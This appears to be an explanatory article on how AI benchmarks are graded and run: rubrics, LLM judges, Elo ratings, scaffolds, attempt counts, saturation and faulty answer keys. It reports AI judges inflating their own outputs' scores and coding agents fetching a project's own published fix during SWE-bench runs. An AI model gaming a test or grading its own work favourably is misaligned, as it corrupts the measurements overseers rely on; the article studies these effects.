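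When an attempt must meet every criterion to pass, adding criteria lowers the score, just as adding steps lowers the success rate on a long task. A model that meets each criterion 99% of the time would fully satisfy 87% of rubrics with 14 criteria but only 58% of those with 55. The median rubric in Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal tasks, has 55 criteria, so Artificial Analysis also reports how often models miss only one or two of them. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, combines the all-criteria rule with partial credit. An attempt that fails any "blocking" check scores zero, and other attempts earn partial credit. This works well if the rubric's writer can tell which faults would make the work unusable.

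Rubrics can also miss errors that nobody thought to list. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their grading doesn't check for false statements outside the criteria, so a report could meet every criterion and still contain an invented fact. Harvey LAB-AA checks for this separately. One model lists statements that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and another reviews the list. If a serious fabrication remains on the list after review, the task scores zero.

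### Short answers and research tasks in FrontierScience

OpenAI's FrontierScience, released in December 2025, contains both short-answer questions and tasks graded with rubrics. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set of 100 Olympiad questions and 60 Research tasks in physics, chemistry and biology.

Former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote the Olympiad questions. Each answer is a number, a formula or a short phrase. One question describes an experiment on how cells process the RNA of a particular gene, and the answer is "RNA polymerase elongation rate".

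Researchers who have doctorates or are studying for them wrote the Research tasks, which should take a specialist at least three to five hours. In one task, the model has to explain how replacing certain nitrogen atoms in a pigment changes its structure and behaviour, and how a chemist could make the new compounds. The rubric gives one point for explaining why the traditional synthesis offers little control over those atoms, and half a point for a vaguer account of its limits. An answer succeeds if it earns at least seven of the ten points.

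GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad questions, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied at 25% on the Research tasks. These models are several generations old.

The 52-point gap for GPT-5.2 does not measure the effect of format, because the Research tasks also have different content, come from different writers and require longer solutions. Measuring that effect would require testing the same problems in both formats, as in the experiments that removed multiple-choice options. The gap also depends on the pass mark, since a model that earned six points on every Research task would score 0%. Although the tasks are open-ended, they are self-contained written problems, with no files to search or software to operate.

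GPT-5 graded both the Olympiad questions and the Research tasks. On the Olympiad questions it only had to decide whether two short answers were equivalent, but on the Research tasks it had to use a rubric to award points for explanations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric is less objective and depends on the judge's ability. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and to their surprise it beat the newer GPT-5.1 on the Research tasks. It may have favoured its own answers when grading, though with only 60 tasks the result could also be chance.

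### Pairwise comparison and Elo ratings

Some qualities, such as clarity, are easier to compare than to mark. In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two submissions for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. In GDPval, professionals compared models' work with a human's. Many leaderboards instead compare models with each other and convert the results to Elo ratings, a system from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of wins is

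1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 comparisons with B. The formula gives 64% when A's rating is 400 × log₁₀(64/36) ≈ 100 points higher than B's. If the tester sets B at 1000, A gets 1100. If B beats a third model, C, by the same margin, C gets 900. The formula then predicts that A would win 76% of comparisons with C, even if no judge has compared them. With many models, a program finds the set of ratings that best fits all the results, usually counting a tie as half a win for each side.

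An Elo rating reflects how often a model's work is preferred to other models' work, not the share of tasks it completes to an acceptable standard. If model A's report is judged better than model B's in 64 of 100 comparisons, the result is a gap of about 100 points, such as 1100 to 1000, whether all the reports are excellent or none is good enough for a client to use.

Only differences between ratings matter, so a tester could add 500 points to every model's rating without changing any prediction. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning at 1000 on AA-Briefcase, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 on its version of GDPval, so a rating of 1650 on one can't be compared with 1650 on the other.

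### AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase, the set of simulated business projects in the Intelligence Index, is graded with both rubrics and pairwise comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced it in June with 91 tasks in four projects, covering data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. Each project has up to five tasks per week. The files include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. Specialists from companies such as Google and McKinsey developed the tasks, which are all private.

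Although the tasks in a project build on each other, a model does each one in a separate run. When a task depends on earlier work, every model can start from the same standard version of it. This makes the tasks easier to grade separately, because a mistake in the first week can't ruin the work in the sixth. But it also removes one of the main difficulties of a long project, which is dealing with one's own earlier mistakes.

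Artificial Analysis grades each submission in three ways:

| Score | Method | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Pass or fail on each criterion | Whether the model followed instructions, found requirements hidden in the files and reached the right conclusions |
| Analytical quality | Comparison with another model's submission | Which analysis is more thorough and better supported |
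| Presentation | Comparison with another model's submission | Which submission looks more professional |

Separate scores for analysis and presentation help expose work that looks polished but is wrong. At launch, Claude Fable 5 led on the rubric and on analysis, while Claude Opus 4.8 tied for first place on presentation. The models that scored best on presentation looked at their finished documents far more often before submitting them than other models did. Fable 5 looked 21 times per task on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro looked about once every ten tasks.

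The headline figure combines all three scores into one Elo rating. To include the rubric, Artificial Analysis turns models' rubric results into simulated head-to-head matches. This discards how well each model did in absolute terms. Fable 5 had the highest Elo at launch, but it met every criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, with an Elo rating of 1811. The highest-rated model from another company is Meta's Muse Wonder Full, with 1729. By the basic Elo formula, Sonnet 5.5 would win about 62% of comparisons between the two. The actual share is probably closer to half, because the fitting method allows for judges sometimes picking the weaker submission. Neither rating measures how many tasks a model completed to a usable standard. The Intelligence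 Index subtracts 500 from the Elo rating and divides by 2,000, so 1811 becomes about 66%, which is easier to mistake for a share of tasks completed.

The judges are three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The pairwise comparisons use newer judges than the rubric does. Artificial Analysis draws one judge from the panel for each verdict, so a biased judge affects about a third of the verdicts and the other two can't overrule it. For the rubric, the same judge always marks a given criterion, so a strict judge is equally strict with every model's submission.

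The rubric judge receives the submission but not the source files it cites. It is instructed to check that citations are present, specific and well-formed, so a convincing reference to a nonexistent passage could pass.

### Judges that favour their own family

A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or it may have written the best answer. Researchers separate the two by comparing several judges' rankings of the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average.

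Hiding the models' names and giving the judges a rubric, two common remedies, did little to stop the judges from favouring their own answers. The bias was slightly smaller when the names were shown. However, the rubric's criteria were broad, such as accuracy and clinical usefulness, and the judges could give rankings that didn't match their scores.

Stricter criteria don't necessarily remove the bias either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or code passes a test, and counted how often a judge passed outputs that had failed. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to make this mistake with their own output than with that of unrelated models. On the coding benchmark, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make it with its own output, although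 it was the most accurate judge overall. Favouritism may not be the only cause of these inflated scores, since a model that misunderstands a problem when it writes the code may misunderstand it again when it marks the code.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, self-preference bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. As a judge, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points relative to a panel, while two Llama models graded their own answers more harshly than others'. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than with rubrics, which is a reason to be cautious about the pairwise parts of AA-Briefcase.

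Judges can also favour other models from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open models, and no judge graded its own output. The other three judges gave Yi's answers 42.1% of the available support, while the Yi judge gave the same answers 49.7%. Yi's answers therefore gained 7.6 points from having a judge of the same family, although the Yi judge's near-even score looks impartial on its own. The average gain across the four families was 6.7 points. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge, which statistically accounted for much of the effect.

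The order of the two answers affected the verdicts even more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order, 55.4% of the verdicts reversed. Testers can show each pair in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie, or randomise the order so that no model gains on average, but many individual verdicts still contain little information.

A panel of judges from different families helps, but Pombal and colleagues found that even a majority vote of five reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The AA-Briefcase panel includes a judge from Google but none from Alibaba. If Google's judge favoured Google's models by 6.7 percentage points and decided a third of the comparisons, Google's share of wins would rise by about 2.2 percentage points. For evenly matched models, that is worth about 15 Elo points, which is more than the 12-point lead Google's Gemini 4 Neon has over Alibaba's Qwen4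 Max. The 6.7 figure comes from older judges and may be too high for this panel. The leaderboard's margins of error, about 10 Elo points either way, account for the limited number of comparisons but not for this kind of bias.

However, Artificial Analysis checked the three judges on Harvey LAB-AA and found minimal bias towards models from their own families. Each criterion is a specific pass-or-fail statement about a legal document, so marking it depends less on taste than ranking medical answers does. All three judges mark every criterion, and the score averages their verdicts.

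### Comparison with a fixed answer key

Scores from an LLM judge depend on which model does the judging, whereas an answer key gives the same result whoever applies it. For example, Surge AI and Artificial Analysis both run Surge AI's GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, but Surge AI grades the answers with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.6 Luna. They also feed the documents to the models differently, and Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. When a developer retires a model used as a judge, the tester has to regrade old submissions with a new one or accept that later scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

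Grading can be consistent and still wrong. SWE-bench's tests are about as consistent as an answer key, but they rejected the same working repairs every time. A tester who finds a faulty test or key can correct it once and rescore every stored answer. A judge model's bias toward its own family is harder to find and correct, because it is spread over thousands of verdicts that may each look reasonable. This bias also raises some models' scores more than others', whereas a wrong key usually lowers the scores of all the models that know the right answer.

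For this reason, small differences between models are more trustworthy with a sound answer key than with an LLM judge, provided the benchmark has enough questions and isn't saturated. Open-ended grading is accurate enough to detect large differences, such as that between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on GDPval. Model rankings also tend to be more stable than scores. Patel and colleagues' three models kept their order under both scoring rules, and the rankings on AA-Briefcase barely changed when Artificial Analysis revised how it calculates Elo.

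Testers can combine the two approaches by checking against a fixed answer wherever part of a task has one. In the invented accounting task, a program could check that the band's October income is $290,000, and a judge would mark only the summary for the manager. Artificial Analysis does something similar in AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 spreadsheet questions. An LLM judge marks every answer, but a program overrides the judge if the submitted number clearly matches the reference.

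## Is the score the model's, or that of its tools, budget and instructions?

An agentic score describes a model together with its set-up. Part of that set-up is the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits during a task. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that in December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on it with one scaffold and 78% with another. Internet access, turn limits and spending can also change a score. Question-answering benchmarks leave the tester fewer choices, but those choices still affect the score.

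### Three ways of running MMLU

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the testing software. Testers were using at least three programs to run MMLU, and each had its own way of reading the model's answer:

- The original program took the most probable of the four letters.
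- HELM's program took whatever text the model found most probable. If that was a word such as "Zygote", the model got no credit, even if the right letter came second.
- The program from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, compared the probabilities of whole answers, each consisting of a letter and the text of the option. The leaderboard used this one.

The prompts differed slightly too. EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options.

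| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B was seven or eight points behind LLaMA-65B with the first two programs and four points ahead with the third, EleutherAI's. With about 14,000 questions, luck can't explain a change of that size. EleutherAI's program raised GPT-NeoX-20B's score from roughly the level of guessing to 33%, so it wasn't simply stricter than the others.

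EleutherAI's contributors later changed the program to match the original, but developers could still choose their own prompts. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) says that developers were reporting scores from non-standard prompts, which made the scores hard to compare. Running one program with one prompt on every model solves most of this problem for MMLU, but an agentic test has much more to standardise.

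### What a tester has to fix

A tester needs to fix and report at least the scaffold, the tools, internet access, the turn limit, the reasoning effort, and how much time and money the model can spend. (A turn is one message from the model, with any tool calls it makes.) For AA-Briefcase, for example, Artificial Analysis uses its own scaffold, Stirrup, for every model. Each model gets a tool for running code and, if it can use images, a tool for viewing them. It has no internet access and up to 500 turns, and the scaffold stops any command that runs for more than 20 minutes.

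Internet access can change what a task measures. Liu and Han (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified for *What Does a Harness Buy?*. In early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the project's own fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked web access. That made the test fairer but less like ordinary programming, where people routinely look things up.

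Turn limits can end a run before the model has finished the task. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the limit on GDPval-AA, its version of GDPval, from 100 turns to 250. A month later, Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort averaged 103 turns per task on AA-Briefcase, so a 100-turn limit on that benchmark would have cut off many of its runs.

Some limits are easier to miss, such as how a scaffold handles a response that reaches the maximum length. OpenCode, one of the scaffolds Liu and Han tested, doesn't prompt the model to continue after such a response. Of the 34 Qwen3.8-27B attempts that ended this way, 33 failed.

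The model itself may also change. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that the hosting company Together AI had switched to a newer version of DeepSeek R1 without changing the name testers used to request it. Results from the two versions therefore look as if they came from the same model.

### One attempt or several

The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p, independently on each attempt. Testers use three measures, shown here for p = 0.8 and k = 3:

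| Measure | What counts as success | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single attempt succeeds | p | 80% |
| pass@k | At least one of k attempts succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 99.2% |
| pass^k | All k attempts succeed | pᵏ | 51.2% |

Pass@1 is how often a user can expect a good result from one try. Testers often run each task several times and average the results to estimate pass@1 more precisely.

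Pass@k is how often at least one of k tries gives a good result. It is useful when someone can recognise the good one, such as by running a program's tests. A client who has three different reports and can't tell which is right gains little from the 99.2%. o1-preview scored 83.3% on contest problems with three attempts at each, so that score is closer to pass@3 than to pass@1.

Pass^k measures reliability, so it suits an agent that has to do the same job every day without supervision, such as processing refunds. Artificial Analysis uses pass^5 for its spreadsheet questions, so a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly all five times.

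*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports all three measures for 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of emails, calendars and saved web pages. GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 was 62.5%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass@3 would have been 94.7% and its pass^3 24.4%, but they were 75.1% and 48.8%. Astra succeeded in all three attempts on about half of the tasks and in none on a quarter of them, so a second or third attempt made a difference only on the remaining quarter.

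Giving a model many attempts can raise its score substantially if there is a good way to check the answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 9% on its public puzzles. Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% with the same model by having it write 2,048 programs per puzzle and checking them against the puzzle's worked examples. ARC Prize concluded that when the amount of computing a system uses can vary, a single score is meaningful only relative to the amount allowed.

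### Reasoning effort and cost

Many models now have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason and how long they keep working. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's AA-Briefcase results at all five of its settings in July 2026.

| Effort | Elo | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1223 | – | – | – |
| Medium | 1470 | – | – | – |
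| High | 1606 | $10.41 | 25.7 | 76 |
| Extra high | 1693 | $14.26 | 34.3 | 91 |
| Maximum | 1720 | $17.79 | 36.2 | 103 |

By the basic Elo formula, Opus 5 at maximum effort would win about 95% of comparisons with itself at low effort and 66% with itself at high effort. Raising effort from high to extra high adds 87 Elo points for $3.85 more per task, but going from extra high to maximum adds only 27 for another $3.53.

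The setting also changed the ranking. At high effort or above, Opus 5 was ahead of every other model, but at medium effort it was behind GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, which had 1505. "Claude Opus 5 leads AA-Briefcase" is therefore incomplete without the setting. (These ratings predate a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates them, so they aren't comparable with the current leaderboard.)

A higher reasoning effort setting doesn't always raise a model's score. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher settings for four models from 2025, and in 21 of 36 comparisons the higher setting gave the same or lower accuracy. But most of their results came from single runs, and "high" for Anthropic's models meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. In the newer ShellBench results, 11 of 12 models did better at their highest setting than at their lowest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% to 48.9%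 and GPT-6 Astra from 60.1% to 64.3%. The exception was Gemini 4 Carbon, which fell from 60.4% to 56.3%. Each developer defines its own settings, so "high" on one model may involve much more computation than "high" on another.

Cost is easier to compare. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts at an estimated $1.10 each, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at $0.19. Sol is probably the better choice for most everyday uses, though a ranking by score alone would put Astra first.

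### Scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) was an early attempt to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

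The researchers compared scaffolds built for each benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Some of the gaps were large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites HAL results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on the SWE-bench tasks with the specialised scaffold and 34% with the general one.

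The best scaffold also depended on the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct.

The CORE-Bench results in December 2025 undermined the HAL designers' assumption that one good scaffold per benchmark would serve all models about equally well. After the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, the HAL team compared four models in both Claude Code and their own scaffold, CORE-Agent.

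| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 appeared to be worse than the older Opus 4.1. With Claude Code, it was far better. It also cost less, at $87 for the whole benchmark according to HAL's *Claude Code* page, compared with $169 for CORE-Agent on its page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. (After the team corrected grading errors, the 78% became 95%, but that second rise had nothing to do with the scaffold.)

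The HAL team wasn't sure why the gap was so large. Anthropic may have trained the newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

### Scaffold effects and chance

Some apparent scaffold effects are just variation between runs of the same test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on τ-bench's shop tasks fell from 67% to 40% when only the scaffold changed. But the test had only 15 tasks, each attempted once, so the drop is a difference of four tasks.

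Liu and Han measured how much of this is chance by rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching scaffolds also typically changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

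No scaffold was best overall. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the others on the larger set of easier tasks, probably in part because of its cut-off responses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. The scaffold also affected cost, by a factor of three to four for one model. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

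Liu and Han estimate that one run on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference between scaffolds only about half the time. CORE-Bench also has 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's nine-point advantage with CORE-Agent could easily be luck. Opus 4.5's 36-point gain with Claude Code is much too large to be luck.

In larger comparisons, the model usually affects the score more than the scaffold does. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, the range of estimated effects is 5.2 times as wide for models as for scaffolds. Liu and Han cite similar results from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a set of over 1,000 professional tasks, where scores span 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold and 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model.

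The scaffold matters most when the models are close. In ShellBench, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of scaffold for 0.4%, but the models ranged from very weak to very strong. Among the top five models, the shares were 65.6% and 16.5%. The three leaders were about a point apart on average, and each came first in at least one scaffold:

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
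|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | **65.3%** | 64.7% | **64.7%** | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | **65.3%** | 60.0% | **63.0%** |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | **63.0%** | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |

Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, and GPT-6.1 Sol graded most of the tasks, including its own attempts. If Sol graded its own attempts too generously, that would affect the comparison between models more than the comparison between scaffolds.

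Part of the scaffold effect in ShellBench comes from how models write up their answers. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but 331 of those failed only because they didn't name the files they relied on. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about sources and outdated information from all tasks, Codex rose from fourth to first among the scaffolds.

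### The same tasks in GDPval and GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA uses the 220 public tasks from OpenAI's GDPval, but changes almost everything else.

| | OpenAI's first results | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Claude in its own app, OpenAI's models with web search and a code tool | Stirrup for every model |
| Compared with | A professional's work | Other models' work |
| Judges | Professionals from the occupation | A language model drawn from a panel of three |
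| Score | Share of wins or ties | Elo rating |

Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude in its app, as a customer would have, so that it could use Anthropic's new feature for creating files. Claude came first in that round in large part because its documents looked good, so its rank may be partly due to the app. In Stirrup, every model can search the web, open web pages and run code, and models with vision can also view images.

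GPT-5.5 has a score in both versions. OpenAI reported that it won or tied 84.9% of comparisons with professionals. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis rated it 1531 on a scale that set human performance at 1000. By the basic Elo formula, that means it would win about 96% of comparisons with a professional. The scaffold, the judges or the Elo calculation could explain the gap, but the published figures don't show which.

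### A common scaffold or a tuned one

When all models use the same scaffold, a difference in their scores has fewer possible causes. Artificial Analysis tests all models "under identical conditions" for this reason, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends that testers either use a fixed scaffold or say which one they used. If each developer uses its own scaffold, the ranking also reflects how much engineering each has put into the test.

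However, identical conditions can still favour one model over another. On ShellBench, Claude Fable 5.2 scores nearly eight points higher than GPT-6 Astra when both use Claude Code, but four points lower when both use Pi. The 42% from HAL's common scaffold was badly misleading for anyone who wanted to know whether AI can reproduce scientific papers at all. A score is a lower bound on what a model can do, since a better scaffold can raise it. After the CORE-Bench result, the HAL team began considering whether to choose scaffolds to suit particular models.

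Tuning can fit a scaffold too closely to the test, and in the worst case the scaffold contains the answers. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard results they had already paid for after discovering that one of τ-bench's official scaffolds included test tasks among its worked examples.

A developer's own scaffold is not always the best one for its model. Claude Opus 5.5 had no clear advantage in Claude Code in Liu and Han's tests, and on ShellBench it did better in OpenClaw and Hermes. GPT-6 Astra scored about the same in OpenAI's Codex as in Pi and Hermes. The large gain for Opus 4.5 may be due more to CORE-Agent's weakness than to any special fit between Claude and Claude Code.

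A common scaffold is better for comparing models, provided it is good enough not to limit any of them, while a tuned one is better for measuring what a model can do. When two models score within a few points of each other, a tester needs several scaffolds and repeated runs to tell which is better. ShellBench tested 12 models with five scaffolds, three effort levels and three attempts at each task, a total of 53,100 runs on 100 tasks.

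## Do broad, open-ended evaluations stay useful for longer?

Removing the answer options from a benchmark doesn't seem to make it last longer. In a study of 60 benchmarks, the open-ended ones had stopped separating the best models about as often as the multiple-choice ones. Many researchers had expected open-ended benchmarks to last longer, because a model can't reach a free-text answer by guessing among options or eliminating them. Few long agentic tasks are old enough to judge whether they last longer, but Artificial Analysis replaced two of its agentic suites after only three months.

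### How to measure saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the top scores are bunched together well below that maximum, the benchmark is called stagnant, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. The definition of saturation does not depend on human performance, because models that have all passed the human score can still differ from each other.

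Their saturation index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's score, s₅, on a test of n items:

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, and R is the gap measured in standard errors. The index is 1 when the two models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

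Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88% on a test with 12,032 questions, the size of MMLU-Pro. The square root of 12,032 is about 110, so SE = √((0.090 + 0.106)/110) ≈ 0.042. R is then 0.02/0.042 ≈ 0.47, and the index is exp(−0.22) ≈ 0.80, which counts as high saturation.

The usual formula for a standard error divides the variance by n, not by the square root of n. With all 12,032 questions, this gives a standard error of 0.4 points, so the two-point gap is about five standard errors and the index is practically 0. By this measure the best model is clearly ahead, although two points may not matter to anyone choosing a model. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated.

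When the researchers switched to the full n, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% kept the same saturation level on the five-level scale. Any count of saturated benchmarks therefore depends heavily on the choice of n, while comparisons between kinds of benchmark are somewhat more reliable.

The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so the index uses the best model's score instead, which means the second condition is always met.

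### Results for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues started from 61 reports that major AI developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They mostly chose text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five of these reports, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, for a saturation index of 0.92. Humanity's Last Exam had an 11.4-point gap between the first and fifth models, for an index of 0.22. LiveBench, whose makers regularly add new questions to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99 even though its best models scored only about 79%, a combination that meets the study's definition of stagnation.

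| Property | Benchmarks compared | Difference in saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | None of note |
| Test data | 56 public, 4 private | None of note |
| Question wording | 14 built from templates, 46 not | Not significant |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
| Known quality problems | 40 with, 20 without | Those with problems more saturated, but 21 months older on average |

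The last two rows show why age is a confounder. A multilingual benchmark may look durable only because developers have had less time to work on it. Benchmarks written by experts, however, held up better than others of similar age.

When the researchers put all the properties into one regression, a benchmark's age and number of items were most consistently associated with saturation. On its own, age had a modest effect. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

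The effect of size is partly built into the index. For the same scores, a test with 16 times as many items has half the standard error and therefore a lower index. The finding still has some use because a larger test can separate models with closer scores, but it would appear even if size had no effect on how quickly models improve.

### What the study can't settle

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark "open-ended" if the model writes its answer instead of picking one. This includes MATH-500, although each of its problems has one short correct answer. Only about four of the 60 benchmarks are agentic: SWE-bench, τ-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model performs through a command line. The study is therefore decent evidence that removing the answer options doesn't keep a benchmark useful for much longer, but it hardly tests whether long tasks with files and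 tools do.

Even the comparison of formats could miss a substantial difference. If 50% of all closed benchmarks saturated but only 30% of open-ended ones did, comparing 28 benchmarks with 31 would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

The evidence on private test sets is weaker still. If half of public benchmarks saturated but only a quarter of private ones did, a sample of four private benchmarks would still include at least two saturated ones about 26% of the time. The finding that privacy makes no difference therefore does not rule out a large benefit from keeping test sets private.

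Broad evaluations also have the weakness of containing few tasks, which the study mentions only briefly. The coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, for example, has 132. In the launch results from Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and the next three models all scored 42%. Comparing the first model with the fourth gives an index of 0.96, or 0.65 with the full n. The benchmark can barely separate the leading models, even though the best one scored less than half the maximum. Adding tasks would help, but they are slow to write and check.

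Wrong answer keys, contamination, and training aimed at a known kind of task can make scores bunch together or stop reflecting ability. Each affects agentic suites differently from question sets.

### Wrong answer keys

Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the score a model can get by answering every question correctly. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, to create a set called MMLU-Redux. More than 9% of these questions contained an error. After accounting for the different number of questions in each subject, they estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error.

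| Subject | Questions with errors | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57% | The key is wrong for about a third of the questions |
| College chemistry | Over 20% | Part of the question became option A, and option D disappeared |
| Logical fallacies | Over 20% | – |
| Formal logic | Over 10% | The key accepts a formula but rejects an equivalent one |
| Professional law | Over 10% | The question doesn't name the jurisdiction |
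| All of MMLU (estimate) | 6.49% | – |

Business ethics, human aging, global facts, machine learning, public relations and MMLU's "miscellaneous" subject also had error rates above 10%. Some errors were in the questions, such as an econometrics question that refers to an "equation 16" it doesn't include.

If a model answered every sound question correctly and missed every faulty one, it would score about 93.5% on MMLU. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, since a model can sometimes infer the intended meaning of an unclear question. Several models score above 90%, so they have little room left to improve.

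Errors can also make models look much worse at a subject than they are. Ten leading models scored 55% to 60% on the 100 virology questions, but 86% to 93% on the 43 without errors. Changes in rank, which Gema and colleagues also emphasise, can reflect small differences in score. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place in virology to a tie for first, but it was originally only three points behind the leader, and a single question separated first place from fifth on the error-free set.

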